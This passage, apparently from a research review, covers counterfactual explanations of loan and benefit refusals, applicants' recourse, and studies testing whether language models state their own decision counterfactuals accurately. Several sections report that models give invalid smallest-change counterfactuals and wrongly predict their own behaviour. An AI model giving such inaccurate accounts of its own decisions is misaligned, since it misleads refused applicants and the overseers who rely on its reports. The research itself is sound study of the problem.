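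The last two columns show two common tests of faithfulness. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the support for the decision falls when the named factors are removed, and *sufficiency* measures how much support remains when only those factors are kept. For a notice with one reason, utilisation or credit history scores best on comprehensiveness, and late payments score best on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues show that, in general, such tests can reverse each other's rankings. They think this happens because "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims about the model, so the right test depends on what the explanation is for.

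They don't recommend ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, because that method fails in the opposite case. Suppose the model adds 4 if the history is short, utilisation is high, or both. An applicant with both problems gains nothing by fixing only one, so the ranking would give neither factor any weight, even though a counterfactual would have to change both.

An applicant refused under written rules has often failed two requirements, either of which would be enough for refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies explanations of refusals under such rules, including refusals of food assistance. In the study, a language model gives each explanation separate scores for whether its reasons are true of the case, whether changing exactly those facts would lead to approval, and its overall quality. If an applicant missed a payment and also failed another requirement,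 "You were refused because of a missed payment" would do well on the first score and badly on the second.

Shanklin and colleagues examined attributions and lists of factors, and say only that a similar analysis may extend to counterfactuals. Counterfactuals seem to have an advantage here, because a statement such as "With utilisation of 30%, we would have approved you" is a definite claim that a single run of the model can settle. The same difficulty arises only if someone reads the statement as a claim that utilisation was the main reason for the refusal.

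### Contesting a refusal

The European right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can contest decisions, and the American notice is meant partly to help correct errors. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that one counterfactual can't help an applicant both contest a decision and get a better one next time, which is known as recourse. For recourse, she needs to hear about things she can change, but to show that the decision was discriminatory, she usually needs to hear about things she can't, such as her race or age.

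Suppose a rejected candidate would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he had been white. A search for counterfactuals may report the extra year because it is the smaller change. Huang and Grote argue that he should still be able to rely on the second counterfactual, whatever its measured distance. That seems right, since the employer's choice of distance measure has no bearing on whether it treated him unlawfully.

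Ruling out discrimination takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or as a black man, but would have accepted as a white man. Changing race and sex only one at a time would miss this discrimination. With five protected characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

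Huang and Grote's argument is less convincing for errors in the data. The $55,000 statement serves both purposes if the lender's mistake is in her income, but it gives her no hint of a mistake in her debt ratio. As they point out, it would be easier and more reliable to show people the data on file and ask whether it is correct.

A third kind of complaint is that the model is generally accurate but wrong about this person. Their example is a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as high-risk for chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual "If you were not vegan, we would not have rated you high-risk" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see what is wrong with it.

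They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from a trained case worker. The firm would then have much less control over which counterfactuals are considered. The proposal also partly answers Bordt and colleagues, who argue that anyone who can query a model should ignore the firm's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. That is good advice for a regulator, but refused applicants normally can't query the model, and this would give them a limited way to do so. However, case workers would be expensive, and none of the laws described so far requires firms to provide this kind of access.

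### Sending both

A lender could avoid most of these problems by giving ranked reasons and several counterfactuals together. For our applicant, the letter might read:

"We compared you with applicants who narrowly qualified. The main reasons for our decision were, in order, your missed payment, your debt-to-income ratio and your income. We would have approved you with an income of $55,000, or with a ratio of 32%, or with no missed payment and an income of $45,000. Having no missed payment would not have been enough on its own."

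This letter would probably satisfy Regulation B, because its first sentence gives specific principal reasons identified by an accepted method. It would also fit the broader reading of the CJEU's paragraph 62, since it covers all the data the model used. The applicant learns what counted against her and what would have changed the result, and the last sentence prevents the most likely misunderstanding. The letter also states its comparison group, which is consistent with Barocas and colleagues' view that firms should at least disclose how they generate their explanations.

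Hashemi and Fathi concede that several counterfactuals can seem to contradict one another, since one may change a factor that another leaves alone. They still see an advantage in offering several, because people can pick the ones that fit what they already know. For example, an applicant who has just been promised a raise may pick a different counterfactual than an applicant who is about to pay off her car.

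*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a further addition, an explanation card, arguing that a formally correct counterfactual can mislead an applicant who doesn't know how stable it is. The paper's sample card for a loan applicant states that the suggested action works only if she opens no checking account and keeps more than 100 Deutschmarks in savings. Such conditions also disclose factors that a bare counterfactual would leave out.

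A letter that gives more counterfactuals reveals more about the model. Our applicant's three counterfactuals show that $13,000 of income counts as much as 13 percentage points of debt ratio, and that a missed payment counts as much as $10,000 of income. If she guesses that the model adds up points, she can work out the whole approval rule from one letter. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist giving diverse explanations because of this risk. A model with hundreds of features would be much harder to reconstruct.

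If a language model makes the decision, the letter's ranked reasons are harder to produce than the $55,000 figure. The lender can confirm that figure by running the model once. To rank the reasons, it has to choose a reference applicant and test the factors in combination, because they may interact. An exact Shapley ranking of ten factors takes 1,024 runs per refusal, and the lender must first work out which ten to test.

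## Whether acting on a counterfactual wins approval later

"With an income of $55,000, we would have approved you" describes the application that the woman in our example has already made, but she will probably read it as advice to earn $55,000 and apply again. That advice can fail even though the statement is true. The lender changed only the income in her file and kept everything else fixed, including the model. By the time she earns $55,000, her other figures and the lender's model may have changed.

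### Refusals that no action can reverse

Models often use factors that an applicant can't change, such as her age or a past default. If these count heavily enough against her, no change she can make will get her approved.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) presents a test for this that works for models that add up a weighted score, as our points rule does. For each factor, the tester lists the values the person could move to and how hard each move would be. The person can't change their age, and their education level can only go up. Solving an integer program, a standard optimisation problem with whole-number choices, then finds the easiest combination of moves that reaches the pass mark or proves that none exists. An ordinary search for counterfactuals can't prove this, because it may miss a combination that would work.

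The result depends on the limits the tester sets. Under our rule, an applicant with 12 missed payments would need an income of at least $120,000 even after paying off every debt. If the tester puts no limit on income, she has recourse in theory. If she earns $42,000 and the tester assumes that nobody can raise their income by more than $20,000, her best possible score is 62 + 60 − 0 − 120 = 2 points, which is too low for approval, so she has no recourse.

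Ustun and colleagues trained several versions of a credit model on the records of 30,000 people, varying a setting that limits how many factors the model uses. The setting made little difference to accuracy, but some versions gave everyone recourse and others did not. The cause was a factor that recorded whether someone had *ever* defaulted on a loan, and Ustun and colleagues suggested recording only recent defaults. The setting also affected how much people had to change. The median person with recourse had to move at least 20 percentiles on some factor under one version (say, from the 40th percentile of payment amounts to the 60th) and at least 39 under another.

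Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, developed a test for any type of model. It lists every set of facts a person could reach and runs the model on each one. If the model refuses them all, the person has no recourse, because no change she could make would get her approved. The only limits they set on these changes were indisputable, such as that age can't fall and that a longer account history makes a person older. On a public dataset of home-equity credit applicants, a simple linear model left 22.2% of the people it refused without recourse. Two more complicated models were about equally accurate, but one left 22.3% without recourse and the other 31.3%, so a lender could help some applicants with almost no loss of accuracy by choosing the first.

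Real applicants face more limits than these, so the true shares for such models would be higher. Limits that link several factors are also easy to miss. With only simple limits on single factors, about 99% of the people the linear model refused appeared to have recourse. DiCE, a tool for generating counterfactuals, gave impossible recommendations to 42.1% of the people refused by one of the other models.

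Both methods test one person at a time. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) presents a method that looks for whole regions of possible applicants whose refusals are fixed, so a lender can find these cases before anyone applies. The method works only for linear models so far. None of these methods would transfer easily to a language model that reads free text, because nobody can list every application a person might write.

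### When one change causes another

A counterfactual usually changes one factor and keeps the others the same, but people often can't do that. As we saw earlier, a raise would also lower our applicant's debt ratio, so she could be approved with an income below $55,000. If she took a new job, she might need more than $55,000.

Suppose another lender uses the same rule but adds two points for each year in the applicant's current job, and requires 72 points. She has been in her job for six years and pays $18,900 a year towards her debts.

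| | Her application | $55,000, all else unchanged | A new job at $55,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed points | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Income | 42 | 55 | 55 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −45 | −45 | −34.4 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Years in current job | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 72 | 70.6 |
| Result | Refusal | Approval | Refusal |

The $55,000 statement is valid for this lender too. But if she reaches $55,000 by changing jobs, she loses 12 points for her years of service and gains only 10.6 from the lower debt ratio, so the lender refuses her again. If she waits a year before reapplying, she has 72.6 points and gets the loan.

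Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice should therefore start from actions and not from changed facts. In their example, a person earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance is at least $225,000. An ordinary counterfactual would be a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in this position save 30% of their salary. Their method works out the new situation in three steps:

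- It finds what is particular to this person. Thirty per cent of the salary is $22,500, so the balance is $2,500 higher than the pattern predicts.
- It applies the action, here a raise to $85,000.
- It recalculates everything that depends on salary. The balance becomes 30% of $85,000 plus the extra $2,500, or $28,000.

The total is then $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is just enough. A $10,000 raise therefore has the same result as the $25,000 raise in the counterfactual.

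They also tested this on 50 people whom models had rated as risky in a German credit dataset. By their measure, following advice that ignored such effects took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. One man's counterfactual was to be six years older, while their method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less.

This approach requires someone to know how the factors affect one another. The debt ratio is simple arithmetic, but the 30% savings rule is a strong assumption. A lender that gets the rule wrong may give worse advice than one that ignores the link. Karimi and colleagues mention that a new job may change both income and length of employment, but leave such actions for later work.

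### Reapplying to a different model

Lenders retrain their models and move their pass marks. If our original lender raises its pass mark from 60 points to 61, an income of $55,000 with all else unchanged is no longer enough. In *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, Ferrario and Loi (2020) discuss cases where someone does what the counterfactual described and a retrained model refuses her anyway. They think it impractical to stop retraining, and propose that lenders keep the counterfactuals they have sent and use them when the model changes.

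A minimal counterfactual is especially fragile because it sits at the decision boundary. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) proved in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, under simplifying assumptions, that the smaller the change in a counterfactual, the more likely a model update is to invalidate it. The $55,000 figure is informative about the old decision because it is close to the boundary, but that closeness also makes it a risky target. A counterfactual income of $60,000 would have told her less about the boundary but would have survived a rise of up to five points.

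When the advice is to change a category, such as type of job, an applicant can't exceed the recommended value to allow for later changes in the model. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) considers a lender that recommends one favourable category at random. If five types of job lead to approval and the updated model rejects two of them, the advice has a two in five chance of failing.

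Even retraining a model with trivial changes can affect whether a counterfactual still wins approval. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) found counterfactuals for neural networks that required only small changes to the input, then tested them on 100 retrained copies of each network. In one experiment, each copy's training data lacked a single record. In another, only the random numbers at the start of training differed. They then tried a remedy, Stable Neighbor Search, which starts from a counterfactual and searches nearby for a point where the model is confident and its output changes slowly.

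| Credit dataset | Failures with one record removed | Failures with a new random start | The same, with the remedy | Average size of change, before and after the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 41% | 56% | 7% | 1.33 and 3.40 |
| Home equity | 30% | 43% | 0% | 0.24 and 1.71 |
| Taiwanese | 30% | 78% | 4% | 1.56 and 3.50 |

The remedy works well, but the person has to change two to seven times as much. Recommending bigger changes would not have been enough on its own, because the size of a change was a poor predictor of whether it would still win approval later. In a neural network, moving away from one part of the decision boundary can bring a person closer to another part.

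A simple points rule would probably do much better than this, since removing one record hardly moves its decision boundary. A lender that replaces one language model with another might do worse, because that is a much bigger change than a new random start, but Black and colleagues did not test such a replacement.

#### When the advice itself changes the model

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious reason why acting on a counterfactual can fail. Suppose an employer's model has learned that good programmers are often very active on GitHub, a site where they share code. The employer tells rejected candidates to become more active there, and many use a tool that makes automatic daily contributions. GitHub activity then no longer indicates skill among these candidates, so when the employer retrains the model on them, the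 new model gives it no weight and rejects the people who followed the advice. If the employer had recommended a master's degree in software engineering, the candidates would have learned something and the new model would probably still have rewarded the degree.

König and colleagues conclude that recourse should recommend only changes to the causes of being qualified, not to its symptoms. They found that such advice stayed valid across a wide range of settings, while ordinary counterfactuals and the causal method of Karimi and colleagues often did not. The effect depends on many people acting on similar advice, so it is probably weaker for a small lender. Lenders still have a reason to check what a counterfactual encourages. Our applicant, for example, could lower her debt ratio by moving a loan into her husband's name, which would leave the household no better able to repay.

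### Principal reasons that lead nowhere

US lenders commonly use feature attribution to choose the reasons in their notices. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) generated lists of four factors with two common tools: SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model around the person's case. They then checked whether changing any listed factor by itself could lead to approval. The table shows their results for linear models, as shares of everyone refused.

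| Dataset | People who could win approval by changing one factor | SHAP lists that name such a factor | LIME lists that name such a factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home equity | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

For home-equity applicants, 77.3% of the SHAP lists named no factor that would have reversed the refusal by itself. That figure slightly overstates SHAP's failures, since for 59% of these applicants no list could have named such a factor. For the rest, SHAP still missed every useful factor nearly half the time. When Cheon and colleagues left out factors that nobody can change, the share of SHAP lists naming a useful factor rose only to 29.7% on this dataset, but from zero to 34.9% on the German dataset.

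A factor that fails this test may still be useful. Removing our applicant's missed payment wouldn't be enough to get her approved, but she would then need only $3,000 more income.

Cheon and colleagues propose choosing reasons by a *responsiveness score*, the share of permitted changes to one factor that lead to approval. The missed payment scores 0 because the only possible improvement leaves her with 57 points. If her debt ratio can fall to any whole number from 44% down to 0%, it scores 0.73, because 33 of those 45 values lead to approval. The basic score unrealistically treats a fall to 32% and a fall to zero as equally achievable, but they also describe a version that accounts for how difficult each change is.

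One of their models behaved so oddly that naming even a responsive factor could mislead an applicant. For one applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would have won approval was a drop of at least $581. Another applicant was using 99% of the available credit, and the model would have approved that person at 66% but not at 55%. A notice that named "income" would have led the first applicant to try to earn more, while a counterfactual would have shown that income had to fall. But "With 66% of your credit in use, we would have approved you" could still hurt the second applicant, who might pay off more than it suggested and be refused again.

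### Whether the law requires recourse

None of the laws described so far requires a firm to offer a refused person a route to approval, or forbids a model merely because some people have no such route. Regulation B requires creditors to give reasons for a decision they have already made, and the European right to an explanation is mainly for contesting a decision. Colorado's August draft came closest, since it required a deployer that refused someone over an incomplete file to say what was missing. Ustun and colleagues propose that lending and hiring models should provide recourse. They suggest that the adverse action notice also list changes that would be enough to win approval, and accept that these changes are not the principal reasons for the refusal.

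Still, the American notice is meant partly to educate applicants. According to the Senate report quoted in *Fischl*, notices should show rejected applicants where their credit was weak. Cheon and colleagues list recourse as one of the notice's aims, along with preventing discrimination and correcting errors.

On one view, this purpose explains why the duty exists but adds nothing to it, so a notice need only state past reasons. The rules support this reading. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, which would make little sense if it had to tell the applicant how to get approved. A reason she can't act on may also be the one that reveals discrimination. And the lender can't know what job she will find. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* points out that a notice can follow the CFPB's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help and still leave her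 without recourse, if each of the reasons it omits would also have led to refusal.

The opposing view is that a misleading route to approval defeats the notice's purpose. The court in *Fischl* objected to GMAC's letter partly because it left Fischl unable to improve his application. An applicant who gives up a secure job for one at $55,000 and is then refused again would have been better off with a vague letter.

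Both views can be right, because the first concerns what a lender must say and the second concerns what it chooses to add. Accurate principal reasons seem to satisfy Regulation B even if none of them shows the applicant how to get approved. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who can do nothing to reverse a refusal, but a United States creditor that did so would break its duty to give reasons. If the lender volunteers a counterfactual, it could at least warn the applicant that the counterfactual assumes her other details stay the same, and that the lender's criteria may change. She needs that warning before she acts, unless the lender promises to honour the old terms.

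### What a language model would need to know

To write a counterfactual that also works as advice, a language model explaining its own refusal would have to predict its decision on the changed application and identify every ground that was enough on its own for refusal. It would also have to know which factors the applicant can change and how each change would affect the rest of her file. General knowledge may help here. For example, a language model could well point out that a new job resets the years of employment, which a search algorithm can't account for unless someone has programmed it to. But the model couldn't work out from its knowledge of itself or the world when the lender will replace it or raise the pass mark, so the lender would have to supply that information.

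*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tested an easier task, explaining refusals under written rules that the model could read. The rules came from three US benefit programmes and four software access systems. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for refusal. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, it would have been refused again because of the home.

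Twenty models explained refusals, most of which had several independent grounds. For the five commercial models, changing the facts cited in the explanation could have reversed the refusal in 92% to 99% of cases. For small open models, the range was 23% to 70%. When a refusal had four or more independent grounds, the commercial models' average fell to 84%.

These figures are generous because they count any change to the cited facts, even one the explanation never suggested. In another test, three small models had to state exactly what the person should change. More than 80% of their answers proposed something usable, but following the advice as written led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time. Thirteen models, including two commercial ones, also wrote explanations addressed to the applicant, and the advice in these led to approval in 8% to 56% of cases. That prompt asked for an explanation,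 not advice, which may account for some of the failures. This last test did not include the strongest commercial models.

The weaker models did considerably better when asked for every rule behind the refusal, but not when asked what the person should change. Access to the rules mattered even more. Without them, the success rate of Gemma-4-31B, the best open model, fell from 97% to 58%, and its rate on public housing fell from 100% to 15%. A language model that makes lending decisions itself has no written points rule to consult, so its success rate may be closer to the lower figures.

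In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets*, Tabei (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes several sets of changes at a time. Software discards those that break limits such as a fixed age, the model that decides applications tests the rest, and the results guide later proposals. With 30 calls to the language model per applicant, the system found more distinct valid counterfactuals on four datasets than three conventional tools did, although one of them, DiCE, changed fewer factors and took less time. The software recalculates figures that its user has declared to depend on others, which could include a debt ratio, but leaves everything else unchanged. The system also tests proposals only on the current model, and an applicant who takes a year to act on a proposal could be assessed by a different model when she reapplies.

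## How accurately language models state their own counterfactuals

Researchers have tested many thousands of counterfactuals that language models wrote about their own decisions. In the most thorough study, models that were asked for any change that would reverse their decision usually gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. When the same models were asked for the smallest such change, most of their answers were false.

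### The test

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, illustrated the test with a hiring decision by Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta:

1. The tester gives the model a résumé and asks whether the candidate is a good fit for a senior software engineering job. The model answers no.
2. The tester asks it to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would answer yes. The model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science.
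3. The tester opens a new conversation and puts the original question to the model with the edited résumé. If it now answers yes, the counterfactual is valid.

The third step needs a new conversation because the old one includes the request for a change that would lead to a yes, and the model may simply go along with it. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested this step in both old and new conversations. When the task was to predict from census descriptions whether people earned more than $50,000, Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 99% of its own counterfactuals in the old conversation but 67% in a new one. On another task, the old conversation made the model less likely to confirm them. A lender therefore learns little by asking a chatbot in the same chat whether its counterfactual is right.

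Passing the test doesn't prove that a model can accurately explain its own decisions. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could also pass by imitating human judgement well in both conversations. Most people can guess that replacing "excellent" with "terrible" will reverse the verdict on a film review, but they would find it much harder to guess the income at which a particular model starts approving loans.

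### Trying every possible case

The test shows whether a change works, but not whether a smaller one would have worked too. Mayne and colleagues got around this by using tasks so small that they could put every possible case to the model:

- **Income:** does a person of a given age and education earn more than $50,000 a year? (1,920 cases)
- **House prices:** is a house with a given floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors worth more than $1.5 million? (1,600 cases)
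- **Heart disease:** does a person of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have it? (1,936 cases)

Once a model had answered every case, the researchers knew its whole decision boundary. They could then look up whether a changed case reversed the answer, and which reversing case was closest to the original. The model's accuracy about real houses or patients didn't matter, because they were testing only whether it could predict its own answers.

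They tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and used two prompts to request a counterfactual for every case. The free prompt asked the model to revise the data so that its answer would have been the opposite. The other prompt asked for the smallest such revision, one that fell just on the other side of the model's "internal decision boundary", and explained how to calculate Gower's distance.

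For valid counterfactuals, they also measured the *excess distance*, which is how much further the counterfactual goes than the closest one that works. Our loan example included the statement that the applicant would have been approved with an income of $90,000, a debt ratio of 20% and no missed payment. Suppose that in the lender's data incomes span $200,000, debt ratios span 100 percentage points and missed payments run from 0 to 10. The statement then changes the three features by 24%, 25% and 10% of their ranges, and its distance is the average of these, about 0.197. The closest change that works, an income of $55,000, has a distance of about 0.022, so the excess distance is 0.175.

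When asked freely, o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, but its average excess distance was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. On income, its best task, it overshot almost as far as the $90,000 statement does, and on the other two more than twice as far. When asked to change a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the biggest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46% of cases. Across all models and tasks, only 2.89% of the free answers were the closest counterfactual.

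The table shows how often the models' answers were valid when they had to give the smallest change.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 19% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 50% | 15% | 32% |
| o3 | 50% | 40% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 11% | 13% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 10% | 21% | 25% |
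| Average | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| Average when asked freely | 97% | 96% | 98% |

When models were asked for the smallest change on the income task, average validity fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. The valid answers were close to the decision boundary, with an average excess distance of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. On average, 14.9% of all answers were the closest counterfactual, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. Most failures were changes that were too small. More capable models were not reliably better. On income, o3 did no better than Gemma 2 27B, a much weaker model.

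### The two failures in a notice

A refusal notice that understates the change needed might read, "We would have approved you if your income had been $46,000." Under the points rule, our applicant would have scored 51 at that income, and the lender would still have refused her. This mistake is particularly harmful because the target looks attainable. She could work extra shifts for a year to earn another $4,000, reapply and be refused again. If a lender's model did as badly as those in the table, it would mislead most people who received such a statement.

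The $90,000 statement fails in the opposite way. It is true, but she may give up because it doesn't tell her that $55,000 would have been enough. It can also mislead her about why she was refused. If the lender's model ignored missed payments, the statement would still be valid, because clearing her record would not hurt her application, but she would reasonably conclude that the missed payment had counted against her. Regulation B allows a lender to cite as reasons only factors it actually used, and running the model on the changed application would not reveal that the missed payment wasn't one of them.

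### Why the models get it wrong

Mayne and colleagues checked whether the design of their experiment had caused these results. They tried 20 wordings of each prompt on Llama 3.3 70B, and none produced answers that were both valid and close. Raising every model's temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, changed little. Using three other distance measures also made little difference, and with them Llama's smallest changes were valid only 12% to 13% of the time.

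The counterfactuals might also have been invalid because the models had no stable decision boundary. To test this, researchers asked Llama the income question in 50 wordings. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.

Difficulty with the arithmetic explains some of the failures, but not those of the best models. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given house, o3 was right in all 1,000 trials and the two DeepSeek models in about 99%. The other four models were right in between 58% and 72%, so miscalculated distances may have contributed to their failures.

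The remaining factor is how well the models can predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering, and found that it did not explicitly try to predict its own answer. It considered what generally makes houses expensive, and often wrote as if the boundary belonged to another model that it could not examine. They then told it to propose at least five changes, predict its own answer to each, and adjust the changes based on those predictions. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the model's predictions were often wrong.

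The researchers suggest that training is the cause. Models learn about the world from text and are then rewarded for good answers, but the usual process doesn't reward them for predicting what they would say in another conversation. The researchers leave open whether this is a fundamental limit. Thirty texts from one model are weak evidence, and such texts may not show how the model reached its answer. Still, the researchers' other checks make the alternative explanations less likely, at least for the stronger models.

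### Why other studies found different rates

Some studies report much higher validity than 36%, mostly because they set different tasks. Mayne and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, as did Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, so their results for that model can be compared fairly directly. The last column of the table shows the results of a narrower request. Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change, while Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked the model to name the parts of the text behind its answer and change only those.

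| Study | Task | Valid when asked freely | Valid with the narrower request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mayne and colleagues | Income, from age and education | 100% | 15% |
| Mayne and colleagues | House prices | 100% | 10% |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Income, from a fuller census description | 67% | 69% |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | 70 decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan | 90% | 47% |
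| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Film reviews, positive or negative | 94% | 83% |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | School maths problems | 13% | 10% |

Film reviews are easy because the words that express an opinion are obvious. In the maths task, the model had to rewrite a problem so that its answer became a particular number. In one example, a Llama model was aiming for 25, but the correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when given the problem afresh. Credit allows more error, since an applicant only has to pass a threshold, but a lender's counterfactual also has to get a number right.

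Free validity was 100% on Mayne and colleagues' income task but 67% on the census income task, although the question was nearly the same. Mayne and colleagues gave the model two facts and a list of permitted values. The census descriptions, which are more like a loan application, contained more facts, including the person's occupation, and the successful counterfactuals altered only about 9% of the text. Changing both of two facts is probably a surer way to get a different answer than changing a few of many.

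Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on four tasks and found that its counterfactuals worked only on film reviews. They kept only cases where the model's first answer was correct, but a loan refusal has no clear equivalent of a correct answer. They also tried several wordings and considered even one unreliable wording a serious problem, because users phrase their questions in many ways. This is less of a problem for a lender, which can choose one wording and keep to it.

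Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, although they tested only small models. They asked the models to change as few words as possible, and concluded that the resulting counterfactuals could be both faithful and close to the original text but needed to be checked individually. The texts were film review excerpts and food recall titles. A recall title usually names the hazard in a word or two, so the words to change are easy to identify.

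### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Mayne and colleagues' smallest-change test on the models of late 2026, so the best measurements of overshooting come from models that have since been replaced. Two 2026 studies measured related abilities.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on judging how two sentences relate. Validity rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. This seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues, who found no clear link with general ability. The difference may arise because the ten models ranged from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, so some were very weak, and because general knowledge of language helps a lot on these tasks. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much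 of the text each model left unchanged, but this doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have worked.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. In one task, the model had to write a small edit that would reverse its answer. They scored each model by how far it beat a simple predictor based only on the model's usual behaviour, with 0 meaning no better than the predictor and 1 the maximum. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best average, 0.147. The predictor automatically scores zero on the edit task and one other, so the models' lead on the remaining tasks is probably even smaller.

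One test used a maths problem about two people's combined weight, with a correct answer of 623 pounds. The testers added a remark that one person's recorded weight was 497 pounds, one less than the problem implied. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both predicted that the remark would make no difference, but GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten tries and Gemini in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction and changed its answer in only three tries. A note in a loan file that contradicts a figure elsewhere could similarly affect a decision, and the model might then wrongly state that the note made no difference.

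### Attempts to improve them

Changing the prompt has had mixed results. Asking a model to identify the grounds for its answer before writing the counterfactual sounds sensible, but for Llama 3.3 70B it cut validity on the 70 decisions from 90% to 47%. Kalyvas and colleagues found that this method produced smaller edits, which matched the evidence people had marked as important more closely, but generally worked less often. A lender could therefore make its explanations look more convincing while making them less accurate. In 12 of 20 comparisons, the most valid counterfactuals came from asking for them in the same conversation as the original decision. (The test itself should still use a new one.)

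Training seems more promising, but nobody has a large collection of faithful explanations to train on. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used substitutes that merely scored better than the model's own explanations. Counterfactuals partly avoid this problem, because a trainer can run the model on the changed input and see what it does.

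Zeng and colleagues trained three open models by rewarding them for accurate answers about their own behaviour, and all three improved. However, a model trained on these questions could sometimes predict another model's behaviour better than that model could itself, so the models may have learned how language models behave in general. This hardly matters for a notice, because whether a counterfactual is true doesn't depend on who wrote it. But it weakens the case for asking the model that made the decision, and a lender might do as well or better by asking a stronger one.

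*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour found mainly in real conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 answers when two of its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". After training on thousands of such experiments, models became substantially better at judging whether a given edit would change their behaviour, even for prompts from a source not used in training. Training them to explain the behaviour in their own words gave weaker and mixed results. The yes-or-no task is also easier than a lender's, which includes finding the edit. As Karvonen and colleagues note, anyone with access to the model could test a proposed edit by running the model on the edited prompt.

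*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for mentioning the factors that reverse its decision when changed, and for leaving out the rest. Such training would suit counterfactuals better than principal reasons. For example, the model might leave out our applicant's missed payment, even though it can be her first principal reason.

Other methods rely on testing instead of better predictions. Randl et al. (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, have the model write many varied candidates and keep one that passes the check. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lets a model give the changed case to a fresh copy of itself and see the copy's actual answer. Both methods find counterfactuals by search, so the results are not self-generated.

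### From small tasks to real files

Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse on realistic data, because it has more features and the closest counterfactual is therefore harder to find. That seems likely, but a lender can't assume its own failure rate would match theirs. They gave every combination of facts equal weight, including unlikely ones such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. Real applicants are distributed differently, and if many of those refused only just missed approval, small changes would reverse the decision more often. Their averages also combine changes in both directions, such as from a cheap house to an expensive one and the reverse, but a refusal notice only needs a change from refusal to approval.

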